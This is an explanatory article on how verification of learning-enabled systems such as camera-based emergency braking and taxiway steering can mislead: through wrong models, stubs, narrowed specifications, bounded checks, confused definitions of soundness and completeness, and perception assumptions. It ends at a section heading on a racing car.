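# How verification of learning-enabled software can go wrong: models, stubs, specifications, coverage, unsound tools and the assurance arguments built on them

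## What does a "verified" result for learning-enabled software claim?

Learning-enabled software combines conventional code with at least one component trained on data. In a car's emergency braking system, for example, a neural network detects obstacles in camera images, and conventional code uses the network's output to determine when to brake. Aircraft, drones and industrial robots contain similar software. Because failures in such systems can injure people, developers verify them, which means checking by proof, exhaustive search or testing that the system meets a stated property. A property, also called a specification, is a precise statement such as "the car stops before it reaches the obstacle". A verifier is a program that performs the check and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

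The word "verified" does not by itself specify what was proved. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, slides on the seL4 operating-system kernel, calls the term "overloaded". She sorts claims by the strength of the property, from "no division by 0" to full agreement with a specification, and by how closely the thing analysed matches the real world. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, makes a similar complaint and adds that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Both write about ordinary software. A close match to the real world is harder to achieve with a trained component, because nobody can write an exact formula for the images a camera will deliver.

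### A car that stops in time

A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Its trained camera detector reports an obstacle 25 m ahead. The brakes engage after 0.2 s and then slow the car at 6 m/s². The property to verify is that the car stops before reaching the obstacle.

During the delay the car covers 15 × 0.2 = 3 m. Braking from 15 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 2.5 s, at an average speed of 7.5 m/s, which adds 18.75 m. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the whole stopping distance is

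d = v²/(2a) + vt = 15²/12 + 3 = 21.75 m.

That is less than 25 m, so the verdict is "holds", with 3.25 m to spare.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) studies a similar car, which pairs a trained detector from the YOLO family with a rule-based controller that chooses between no braking, light braking and maximum braking. If the detector misses the obstacle, the car does not brake. The required gap in that study is 5 m, so the car in the example, with its gap of 3.25 m, would fail.

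*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a larger version. One network estimates the distance from images of 32 × 32 pixels, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second. The check covers every starting distance up to 60 m and every speed up to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells. On the greyscale version, the procedure verified 6,536 cells and found an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method, from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), left 3,868 of the same cells "unknown".

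Many of the 3,464 unsafe cells would be unsafe under any controller. Full braking in this benchmark gives 7.93 m/s², so a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. By that arithmetic, nearly a third of the grid consists of starting points from which no controller could have avoided a crash.

### What each kind of check examines

Five methods produce most of the results that people report as "verified" or "tested".

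- **Proof** examines a formal description of the system and derives the property from it by logical steps, as the formula above does for any speed one cares to put in.
- **Model checking** examines every state that a simplified model can reach, such as every sequence of detector outputs and brake commands.
- **Neural network verification** examines the trained network itself and bounds its outputs over a whole set of inputs, for example all images within a small change of brightness.
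- **Simulation** examines the software's behaviour on chosen trips through an artificial world.
- **Road testing** examines the actual car, on the roads and in the weather that the testers happened to get.

Checking the network alone does not establish what the car will do. *Closing the Loop* (2026), by the same three researchers, distinguishes open-loop verification, which certifies a network in isolation, from closed-loop verification, which includes the motion of the vehicle. The difference matters because each brake command changes the next image. A detector could keep its distance error below a metre on every frame, and the car could still stop too late.

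Road tests could help, but they are slow and sometimes dangerous. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a study in which a crude simulator reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. That is encouraging, although the field test had already exposed those bugs. The amount of testing required is another obstacle. According to Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, realistic random testing can measure software failure rates down to about one in 10,000. He cites an estimate that it would take 114,000 years of testing to reach the rate aviation rules set for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

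### The result as a conditional

Whatever the method, the result has the form of a conditional: given this model, this harness, these limits and a correct verifier, this property holds. (In a road test, the car itself takes the place of the model.)

The model is the simplified description of the vehicle, sensors, surroundings or code that a verifier or simulator works on. In the example, it consists of a point moving along a line with constant deceleration and a detector reduced to the statement "reports the obstacle at 25 m". The harness is the code that sets up the inputs, calls the software under test and checks the outcome. In the example, it places the obstacle, sets the speed and checks whether the gap reaches zero. The harness often includes a stub, a simple replacement for a component that the software under test depends on, such as a function that always returns "obstacle at 25 m"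 in place of the neural network. The limits set how far the check goes, such as how many seconds of driving it covers.

A recent result for ordinary software has all of these parts. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions. The proofs start from 239 specified entry points (the harness), cover inputs under 64 MB (the limit) and apply to a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux environment (the model). The property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, so a library could satisfy it and still return the wrong answer every time.

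The trusted base of a verified result is everything that must be correct for the result to hold but that nobody verified. The developers of the seL4 kernel publish theirs, which few projects do. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. The developers also assume that the proof checker handled this proof correctly. They leave that assumption off the list because they consider it different in kind, and they think the listed ones are much more likely to cause problems. Rushby similarly ranks errors in turning requirements into formal statements as the greatest danger, followed by gaps in the analysis, with flaws in the tool a distant third. Both judgments rest on experience with mature theorem provers and may not hold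 for the newer tools for neural networks.

Applying a verifier's result to the real car therefore takes two inferences. The first is from the output "holds" to the claim that the property is true of the model. This requires a sound verifier, meaning one that outputs "holds" only when the property is true of what it analysed. The second is from the model to the car. No verifier makes this inference, because the car is not among its inputs.

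"Braking system verified" would be an incomplete summary of the result from Akinwande and colleagues. In their check, a trained image generator stands in for the camera, and they write that their guarantees hold for this surrogate system. They trained their own generators on simulated frames, and no formal guarantee connects the generators to the camera. For the colour version of the benchmark, they also replaced the released perception network with an easier-to-verify type. The released network estimated distances more than twice as accurately, so a builder would not choose the network used in the colour results.

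### How each assumption can fail alone

The car example has few enough assumptions to test one at a time. Each row below changes only one of the original numbers.

| The check relies on | On the road | Distance needed | Distance available |
|---|---|---|---|
| a speed of 15 m/s | the speed sensor reads low and the car does 16.5 m/s | 25.99 m | 25 m |
| braking at 6 m/s² | a wet surface allows only 5 m/s² | 25.5 m | 25 m |
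| a delay of 0.2 s | a busy computer takes 0.5 s | 26.25 m | 25 m |
| detection at 25 m | in low sun the detector reports the obstacle at 21 m | 21.75 m | 21 m |
| an obstacle that stands still | a pedestrian walks towards the car at 1.5 m/s | 21.75 m | 20.95 m |

The car hits the obstacle in every row, and in every row the original verdict remains "holds", because the arithmetic behind it was correct.

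The harness, the limits and the verifier can also each fail alone. Suppose the stub returns distances in metres but the real detector sends feet. With an obstacle at 25 m, the brake code receives 82, treats it as metres and delays braking. Or suppose the check covers only the first 2 s of driving, with the obstacle at 21 m. After 2 s the car has travelled 20.28 m and is still moving at 4.2 m/s. The check finds no collision and reports "holds", though the car needs 21.75 m to stop. A bug in the verifier that dropped the delay term would give a stopping distance of 18.75 m, so the verifier would wrongly report "holds" for an obstacle at 20 m.

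Small deviations also add up. A speed of 15.5 m/s, braking at 5.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.25 s are each harmless alone, but together they mean the car needs 25.7 m to stop. An engineer who tests each assumption separately and judges each small deviation tolerable can miss this.

An assumption that was true at release can become false later, for example when brake pads wear or a supplier changes the camera. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, warn that operation outside the known assumptions can invalidate earlier results. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, ask for an explicit statement of what an assurance result does and does not guarantee, and of how sensitive it is to changes in context. For the braking car, the statement could be that the result still holds if braking falls to about 5.1 m/s² or the delay rises to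 about 0.41 s, provided that nothing else changes.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that it serves its intended purpose. Luckcuck repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which the question for verification is "Am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "Am I building the right product?"

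Comparing 21.75 m with 25 m is verification, while validation means checking whether "stops before it reaches the obstacle" is the property people wanted. A car that brakes with full force for a drifting plastic bag satisfies the property but could be hit from behind. Engineers also use "validating a model" to mean comparing it with measurements, for example to see whether a deceleration of 6 m/s² is accurate for these tyres on this road.

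Rushby similarly distinguishes correctness from what he calls perfection. Software is correct if it meets its requirements, and perfect if it never fails in operation. Perfection includes a judgment that the requirements were right, so correct software can be imperfect. Rushby thinks safety-critical systems usually fail this way, and he cites aircraft incident reports in which developers had built the software to the wrong requirements. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the seL4 proof, gives the same warning about its own work in *The Proof*: formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

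Validation requires measurements, test drives and people who know the roads, because no verifier can do it. Its findings usually go into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

### False passes and false alarms

A verification result can mislead in two ways. A false pass is a result of "holds" or "passed" for a system that violates the property when it is used. A false alarm is a reported violation that cannot occur in the real system.

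A cautious engineer might enter 5 m/s² for the brakes, get 25.5 m and read "violated". If the brakes always deliver 6 m/s², that is a false alarm. False alarms waste time, but they are usually discovered, because a verifier that reports a violation can usually supply a counterexample: a starting speed, a distance and a sequence of events that ends in a crash. The engineer can replay it on a test track and see that the car stops in time. Akinwande and colleagues include a similar check in their procedure, which recomputes every apparently unsafe run in more precise arithmetic before marking the cell as unsafe.

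A false pass comes with no counterexample to replay. Some theorem provers write out a log of the proof for an independent program to check, which guards against faults in the prover. This check can't catch a wrong braking figure, because the proof takes that figure as a premise. People are also less likely to investigate a "holds" result, which is the one they were hoping for, than a "violated" result, which delays the release.

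Many mistakes in a model also make a "holds" result more likely. A model that omits a way for the system to fail has fewer bad runs to find. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an AI system writing a model of ordinary software can drop an error path and the proofs still go through. It cites a benchmark team that asked Claude for a formal description of the consensus code in Etcd, a distributed database. Claude returned essentially the textbook protocol from a paper's appendix, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax and around 46% on agreement with the actual code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this point, but the figures come from the outside team.

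Engineers usually discover a false pass when they test the real system. Farrell and colleagues describe software for a robot arm that grasps space debris. Its developers had formalised 20 requirements and used proof, simulation and a physical testbed. Tests on the hardware revealed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. Rushby wants safety-critical software tested thoroughly even after a comprehensive proof, because tests also check the assumptions behind the proof. He adds that a failure in final testing calls the assurance of the whole system into question. This is because a verified result is conditional. If the braking car hits a dummy on the test track under the stated conditions, at least one premise behind "holds" is false, and the engineers cannot tell which from the crash alone.

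## What do "sound" and "complete" mean, and what goes wrong when they are confused?

Relying on a verifier's "holds" result assumes, among other things, that the verifier is sound. Researchers define "sound" in several ways, and under some definitions a sound tool can still report "holds" for a false property.

A verifier is sound if it answers "holds" only when the property is true of the model, and complete if it answers "holds" whenever the property is true of the model. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the terms this way for neural networks. If H stands for "the verifier answers 'holds'" and P for "the property is true of the model", soundness is H → P and completeness is P → H.

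| Answer | Property is true of the model | Property is false of the model |
|---|---|---|
| "holds" | correct | wrong, and leads to a false pass (a sound verifier never gives this answer) |
| "violated" | wrong, a false alarm (a complete verifier never gives this answer) | correct |
| "unknown" | undecided (a complete verifier never gives this answer) | undecided |

Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone. A tool that always prints "unknown" is sound, and one that always prints "holds" is complete. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, compares the first to a bank that stops all card fraud by rejecting every payment. He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that for most interesting properties of ordinary programs, no tool can be both sound and complete on every program. This limit does not apply to ReLU networks, a common type of neural network described below, though exact answers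 can take a very long time to compute.

### Other definitions in use

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines soundness as above but defines completeness more strictly: a complete solver must never answer "unknown" and must be right whenever it answers "violated". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) makes the second of these requirements part of soundness instead. A sound verifier produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete one always produces one or the other in finite time. A tool that sometimes reports violations that cannot occur, but never wrongly answers "holds", is therefore sound by the 2019 definition and unsound by the 2024 one.

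*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines soundness probabilistically, so that a sound algorithm gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ. If δ is 1%, a developer who runs 1,000 such checks could expect up to 10 wrong answers.

In bug finding, the meaning of "sound" can reverse. According to Smaragdakis (2016), a sound dynamic analysis (one that runs the program) typically warns only of true bugs, whereas a sound static analysis (one that examines the code without running it) catches all bugs. Both usages make sense because a bug finder is used to support the claim that there is a bug, and a verifier the claim that there is none. In his lecture slides, Smaragdakis writes that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". But usage also varies within bug finding. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, take soundness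 to mean detecting all errors of a certain class.

Whether an error makes a tool unsound or incomplete depends on what the tool is for. In Meyer's example, an analysis wrongly labels some live code as dead, meaning that the code can never run. In a style checker, this is a false alarm, so the checker is incomplete. In a compiler that deletes dead code, the same error removes instructions the program needs, so the compiler is unsound.

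A vendor may truthfully call a testing tool sound because every crash it reports is real. A buyer of safety software who has the verifier's definition in mind will then mistake an empty report for proof that no crash is possible.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many neural networks are built around the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a network with two of them,

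y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

At least one of the two terms is always zero, so y is the absolute value of x and its true range is [0, 1].

Interval analysis estimates the range of y by carrying a lower and an upper limit through one operation at a time. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. The same is true of −x and ReLU(−x). Adding the two ReLU intervals gives [0, 2]. This interval contains every value y can take, so the method is sound. But the interval is too wide, because y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, and the method does not account for both terms depending on the same x.

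The property "y is at most 1.5" is true, but the interval [0, 2] does not establish it, so the answer is "unknown". (Some tools answer "violated" here, according to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*.) Splitting the inputs at x = 0 is enough to prove the property. For x in [−1, 0], the first term is 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so y is at most 1. For x in [0, 1], the first term lies in [0, 1] and the second is 0, so y is again at most 1. The answer is therefore "holds".

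This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier uses a fast method to compute a sound bound for the whole input region. If the bound is too loose, it splits the region and tries again on each piece, until it has proved every piece or found a real counterexample. The choice of split affects the amount of work. To prove "y is at most 1.2", one split at 0 is enough, but a split at 0.5 leaves a bound of 1.5 on [−1, 0.5], which then needs a second split, for example at −0.25.

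Splitting the inputs does not always lead to an answer. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, but on any piece of width w with positive x, interval analysis gives an upper bound of w, so it never proves "y is at most 0", however small the pieces become. Many complete verifiers instead split on the ReLUs, treating positive and negative inputs to each unit as separate cases. Once every unit has a fixed case, the network is a linear function on that piece, and standard methods find its exact maximum.

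### Why exact answers are costly

Each ReLU in a network is either active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations. The networks in ACAS Xu, a widely used set of test problems on aircraft collision avoidance, have 300 ReLUs each, and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Most of these cannot occur, and a good bound settles many others at once. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

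No known method is fast on every network, however. Szász and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and others that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but a fast method for finding one whenever it exists would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can encode it, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 for every other choice of values. To rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5, the network can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. An input that makes all these quantities zero satisfies every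 clause, so proving that no such input exists is the same as proving that the clauses can't all be satisfied at once.

VNN-COMP 2025 included 100 problems of this kind, with up to 100 variables and known answers. Three tools got all of them right. A fourth, PyRAT, is complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", according to its developers, but it proved only 9 of the 50 true properties before the time limit. Completeness is therefore a weak guide to how often a tool will return an answer within a time limit.

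### When a search finds nothing

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes testing as a way to ease this burden by giving up provable guarantees. Suppose we test the property "y is at most 0.9" on the two-ReLU network at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The outputs are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so all three tests pass, but the property is false because y = 1 at x = 1.

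A tool that runs these three tests and reports "holds" if none fails is complete. When a property is true, there is no violation to find, so the tool always reports "holds". It would still be complete if it ran no tests and reported "holds" every time. Szász and colleagues make the same observation about heuristic searches for misclassified images, provided that the search runs the network as deployed. Because "complete" suggests thoroughness, a tool's advertising could use the word correctly and still mislead readers.

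More tests help, but how much they help depends on the number of inputs. Violations of "y is at most 0.9" fill a tenth of the range of x, so 50 random tests would all miss them only about 0.5% of the time. But if a network has 30 inputs and fails only when each lies in one particular tenth of its range, a random test hits the failure with probability 10⁻³⁰.

SobolBox, an entry in VNN-COMP 2025, works by sampling and local search, and its developer openly labels its "holds" answers "high-confidence but unsound". It solved all 32 problems in a set where the networks have two inputs. On the 3-SAT problems, it got 10 of 100 right and received 33 penalties for wrong answers. On a set of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, the organisers credited 413 of its "holds" answers and penalised 403 others. (That count accepts counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth, to allow for rounding.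 With no tolerance, the penalties drop to 21.)

Another entry, NNV, returned "holds" on 190 of 200 image-classification problems and came first on that set under the zero-tolerance rule. With the small tolerance, 19 of those answers were wrong, and its points fell from 1,900 to −1,140. NNV includes a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains these results.

Bounded checks have a similar weakness. Bounded model checking, for example, searches all executions of a program only up to a set limit, and the check of the braking car in the previous section covered only two seconds. The car check's result, "holds", was correct for "the car does not hit the obstacle within 2 s" but wrong for "the car stops before it reaches the obstacle". A bounded check alone provides no evidence, not even a probability, about what happens beyond its limit. Extending the result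 takes a separate argument, for example that every later state repeats one the check has already covered.

### Reading "unknown" as a verdict

"Unknown" and "timeout" describe the tool and its time limit. They are easy to misread as verdicts on the network, in either direction.

In VNN-COMP 2025, one set of 200 problems asked whether small changes in pixel values could alter the output of an image classifier. The proposers had already removed most images for which an attack program could find a violation, along with those that were easy to verify. The best tool proved 125 cases, found no violations and left 75 undecided. The true robustness rate is therefore between 62.5%, if all the undecided cases are failures, and 100%, if they are all passes. It may be near the top of that range, since the attack failed on these images, but a failed search does not prove that no violation exists.

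In the braking benchmark from the previous section, by contrast, about nine in ten of the cells that the earlier method left "unknown" were probably unsafe. This estimate assumes that the earlier method and the later procedure of Akinwande and colleagues analysed equivalent networks. If so, an engineer who had counted the "unknown" cells as passes would have approved thousands of starting points that end in a crash.

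Treating timeouts as passes also rewards setting a shorter time limit, because that raises the pass rate. The competition's scoring discourages guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing gains points on average only if more than 93.75% of guesses are right.

Treating "unknown" as a failure is safer, but it may lead engineers to discard a good network in favour of a worse one that is easier to verify, like the one in the colour version of the braking benchmark.

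### Sound for which model?

A verifier is sound relative to a type of model, so "sound" means little until someone names that model. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes verifiers that translate a network and its property into a logical formula. If the formula is valid, the property is true. Completeness, however, requires that linear arithmetic can express every function in the network exactly. It can express a ReLU this way, but the verifier has to approximate a smooth curve such as the sigmoid and may lose completeness as a result.

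The largest gap is often between the network that is analysed and the deployed network running on particular hardware. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for a network in exact arithmetic but unsound once a computer rounds the network's calculations. For ordinary software, Smaragdakis warns that analyses that are sound for a restricted version of a programming language are typically unsound for the full language.

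Readers can compare a claim such as "sound for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic" with the product, but if the claim is only "sound", they may assume that it covers the whole car.

### Narrowing the property until the tool accepts it

An engineer with an incomplete tool and a deadline may be tempted to change the question. Interval analysis returns "unknown" for the property "y is at most 1.5" with x in [−1, 1]. If the engineer shrinks the input range to [−0.75, 0.75], the computed interval becomes [0, 1.5] and the result changes to "holds". This change is harmless because the property was also true on the original range. But the same method works on the false property "y is at most 0.9". With x restricted to [−0.45, 0.45], the tool returns "holds", but the inputs that violate the property are no longer checked. Both results are correct for the narrowed ranges. The error is to report them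 as though they covered the original range.

Many properties in research benchmarks are narrow enough for current tools to handle. In VNN-COMP 2025's MetaRoom set, which concerns indoor robots, the property allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. PyRAT solved all 100 of these problems under the zero-tolerance rule, but a robot rolling over a carpet would shake its camera far more. The organisers' report also openly describes networks that the proposers had simplified, including an object detector whose main part they replaced with a much smaller network. These choices are reasonable for comparing tools, but a manufacturer that made similar ones would need to show that the verified range covers what the product will meet in use.

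### The case for deliberate unsoundness

Some experts on ordinary software defend unsound analysis. The best-known defence is *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto that Livshits and colleagues published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2015. They write that every realistic tool they know of for analysing whole programs deliberately makes unsound choices. Their example is `eval`, a JavaScript command that runs text as code. A sound analysis would have to assume that `eval` might do anything, which would make the results useless for most programs. Practical tools often assume instead that it does nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance.

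The manifesto calls an analysis "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly, with specific, well-identified exceptions. It defends such analyses partly on the grounds that code editors and general bug finders can tolerate missed cases, and it explicitly contrasts these bug finders with program verifiers. Meyer adds a practical reason to avoid excessive caution. Missed errors do more damage than false alarms in principle, but programmers abandon a tool that buries useful warnings under irrelevant ones.

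Chapman is less forgiving in his slides for a talk on formal verification. He attributes the view that soundness doesn't matter to vendors of unsound tools, and warns that trust in verification tools is "hard-won and easily-lost". There is also some evidence that people overestimate how much soundness reduces performance. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, by Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues, summarises a 2025 study by Isychev and Lohar of tools that speed up numerical programs by lowering their precision. The unsound tools sometimes exceeded the permitted error by several orders of magnitude, while improved sound tools could match their performance. The study covers one narrow task, so its findings may not hold for whole programs.

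Livshits and colleagues raise the objection most relevant to learning-enabled software, that calling an analysis "sound modulo" some feature does not help the reader if nearly every real program uses that feature. In a braking system, the trained detector is the equivalent of `eval`. An analysis of the conventional code that allowed the detector to output anything would always find a crash, because a detector that never reports an obstacle never triggers the brakes. So the analyst assumes the detector's errors are limited, for example to a distance error below one metre. The result is sound modulo the detector, which is the component that most needs checking.

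## How can a model or simulator misrepresent the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings?

Even a sound verifier can report that a property holds when the real car violates it, because the model it checks may differ from the car. A model can be wrong in four ways. It can have the wrong dynamics, so that it mispredicts how the vehicle moves. It can misdescribe what the sensors report. It can omit events in the surroundings, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Or it can drop a relevant detail when it simplifies the system by abstraction. Each kind of error takes different evidence to expose. For example, a brake test can reveal wrong dynamics, but not that the model omits pedestrians.

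### A valid proof about the wrong road

The car in the running example needs 21.75 m of the 25 m available. If a wet road cuts its deceleration from 6 to 4 m/s², the stopping distance becomes

d = 15²/(2 × 4) + 15 × 0.2 = 28.125 + 3 ≈ 31.1 m.

The proof that the car stops in 21.75 m is valid only for a dry road. If the car brakes from 15 m/s at only 4 m/s², it reaches the obstacle after 22 m of braking and is still moving at √(225 − 2 × 4 × 22) = 7 m/s, about 25 km/h.

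The engineer could instead enter a range, such as any deceleration from 4 to 8 m/s². The verifier has to allow for the lowest value, so it returns "violated" unless the engineer limits the speed to about 13.3 m/s (48 km/h). For a property like this one, which requires that something bad never happens, a model that includes everything the real car can do may cause false alarms but cannot cause a false pass. Engineers therefore often widen their models on purpose. But the range has to be wide enough, and 4 to 8 m/s² leaves out ice, where a car may manage only 1 m/s² and would need about 115 m to stop.

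### Events and details that the model leaves out

The braking model contains a single obstacle, which is in view from the start, so no run includes a child stepping out from behind a parked van 12 m ahead. If this happened on the road, the car would travel 3 m before the brakes engaged, brake for the remaining 9 m and hit the child at 10.8 m/s (39 km/h). Widening the ranges of the model's existing parameters would not reveal this collision, because none of them represents a child who appears late, so somebody has to think of the event and add it to the model.

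Abstraction deliberately leaves out details to keep the check small enough to run. The braking model, for example, treats detection as instantaneous, but a real detector processes one image at a time. At four images a second, the car travels 3.75 m between images. If an obstacle comes within range just after one image, the detector first reports it at 21.25 m, which is half a metre too late.

A model can hide bugs when it treats several separate operations as one. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) documents this in ordinary software, ZooKeeper, which online services use to coordinate groups of servers. In ZooKeeper's official model, a server that accepts a new leader updates its records, stores the leader's history and sends an acknowledgement in one indivisible step. In the actual code, these are separate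 operations, and a different thread does the storing. A server interrupted partway through enters a state that does not exist in the model, so the model checker never examines it. When the researchers modelled such operations separately, they found six severe bugs, and the project has since merged the fixes.

The detail was missing because even the simpler official model was too large to check in ten days with three servers, three transactions and up to three crashes and three network failures. Ouyang and colleagues got around this by modelling in detail only the part under examination. They modelled the rest coarsely, but preserved every action visible to other parts. They also ran the model and the code side by side to look for discrepancies.

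Ouyang and colleagues point out that leaving a step out of a model can hide states that the real program reaches and create states that it never reaches. A single simplification can therefore cause both false passes and false alarms. The same error can occur in a model of braking software if one thread updates the obstacle's distance while another is calculating the brake command.

### Why trained perception is the hardest part to model

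The braking part of the model has one uncertain number, which engineers can measure on a test track. To model perception, they would have to describe how the scene produces an image and how the network turns that image into an estimate. A greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible values. A camera on a road produces only a tiny fraction of these, and nobody has described exactly which ones.

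Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) note in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that perception networks can have millions of parameters, and that developers usually train them from labelled examples without formal requirements. They add that small changes in the input can alter the output, and that tools that verify networks in isolation cover only part of the input space.

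Perception errors, unlike ordinary measurement noise, depend on the scene and can persist. A detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun will probably miss her again in the next image.

Most analyses therefore replace the camera and the network with something simpler. The three main substitutes are a worst-case error bound, error rates measured on data, and an assumption generated from the rest of the system.

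### Assuming a worst-case error

The simplest substitute is a limit on how wrong the perception can be. Suppose the car brakes once the detector reports 25 m or less, and the detector overestimates the distance by at most e metres. Braking then begins with at least 25 − e metres left. The car needs 21.75 m to stop, so it stops in time if e is at most 3.25 m.

This result requires no probabilities. It also covers errors that persist from image to image, because the verifier allows any sequence of errors within the limit. But the limit has to hold for every image the detector will process, and tests cannot prove that. If a detector stayed within the limit on 10,000 independent test images, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. At 20 images a second, that is roughly one violation every three minutes. If the detector misses the obstacle altogether,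 there is no distance error to bound, so the analysis has to treat that case separately.

### Measuring error rates on data

Another approach is to run the network on labelled images, count its errors and put the resulting frequencies into a probabilistic model. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

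The researchers divided the taxiway into three bands and the heading into three ranges, and measured how often the network made errors on 11,108 images supplied by their industrial partner. When the aircraft was in the middle band, the network placed it there 96.2% of the time. When it was in the left band, the network reported the left band only 31.9% of the time and the middle band the other 68.1%. An overall accuracy figure would hide this weakness, which matters most when the aircraft is already off course.

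Measured rates depend on more assumptions about the data than a worst-case limit does. The images must match the weather, light and condition of the painted lines that the aircraft will encounter. There must also be enough images of each situation, and images from near the edge can be scarce because a well-steered aircraft spends little time there. The taxiing model also draws a new error independently at each step, so in the model one wrong estimate does not make the next more likely.

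Assuming that detection errors are independent can greatly change a result. Suppose the car's detector misses an obstacle in 10% of images and processes 20 images a second. Five misses in a row delay the report by 0.25 s, or 3.75 m of travel, which uses up the whole safety margin. At the same measured error rate of 10%, this happens to one obstacle in 100,000 if the misses are independent, but to one in ten if they all come from glare that lasts several seconds.

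### Generating an assumption from the rest of the system

Păsăreanu and colleagues' main contribution is to calculate which network outputs the rest of the system can tolerate, rather than starting with a description of the network.

The analysis first checks the controller and the aircraft's motion with perfect perception, to find any faults unrelated to the network. The model of the taxiing aircraft passed this check. The analysis then lets the network's estimates take any value at any time. The algorithm works backwards from the error states (off the taxiway, or turned too far) and marks every sequence of estimates that can lead to one. The remaining sequences form the "weakest assumption". The modelled aircraft stays safe if the network satisfies this assumption, and can reach an error state if it doesn't.

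The resulting assumption can be much smaller than the model. With three position bands, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 bands, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

One version of the assumption refers to both the true and the estimated position, and it gives developers requirements for the network. If the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable, because each makes the controller turn left. At the error rates the researchers measured, the network would give the correct estimate about 31% of the time and an acceptable one about 74% of the time. The requirement is therefore much easier to meet than perfect accuracy, but about a quarter of the estimates in this dangerous position would still be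 unacceptable.

An aircraft's true position is unavailable during operation, so the network has to estimate it. The researchers therefore generated another version that refers only to the estimates and can be used as a monitor. If the network produces a forbidden sequence, the system aborts. The safety proof requires no data about the network, because the monitor checks its outputs as they occur. Data are needed only to predict how often the system will abort. In the probabilistic model, the chance of an abort approached certainty as the run got longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network.

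A monitor of this kind is useful only if aborting is safe. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop, but a car in fast traffic may not be able to. The method can also fail to find any usable assumption. A car's detector can output "no obstacle" both on an empty road and when the car is about to hit a pedestrian, so a monitor that used only this output would have to keep the car from ever moving.

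The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft's motion. In the taxiing model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and steers straight ahead stays on the line, so the monitor accepts a network that reports "centred and straight" for the whole journey. On a real taxiway, a crosswind could push the aircraft off the line. If the camera had frozen on its first image, the network would keep reporting "centred and straight", and the monitor would accept those reports until the aircraft left the taxiway.

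### A racing car verified against a lidar model

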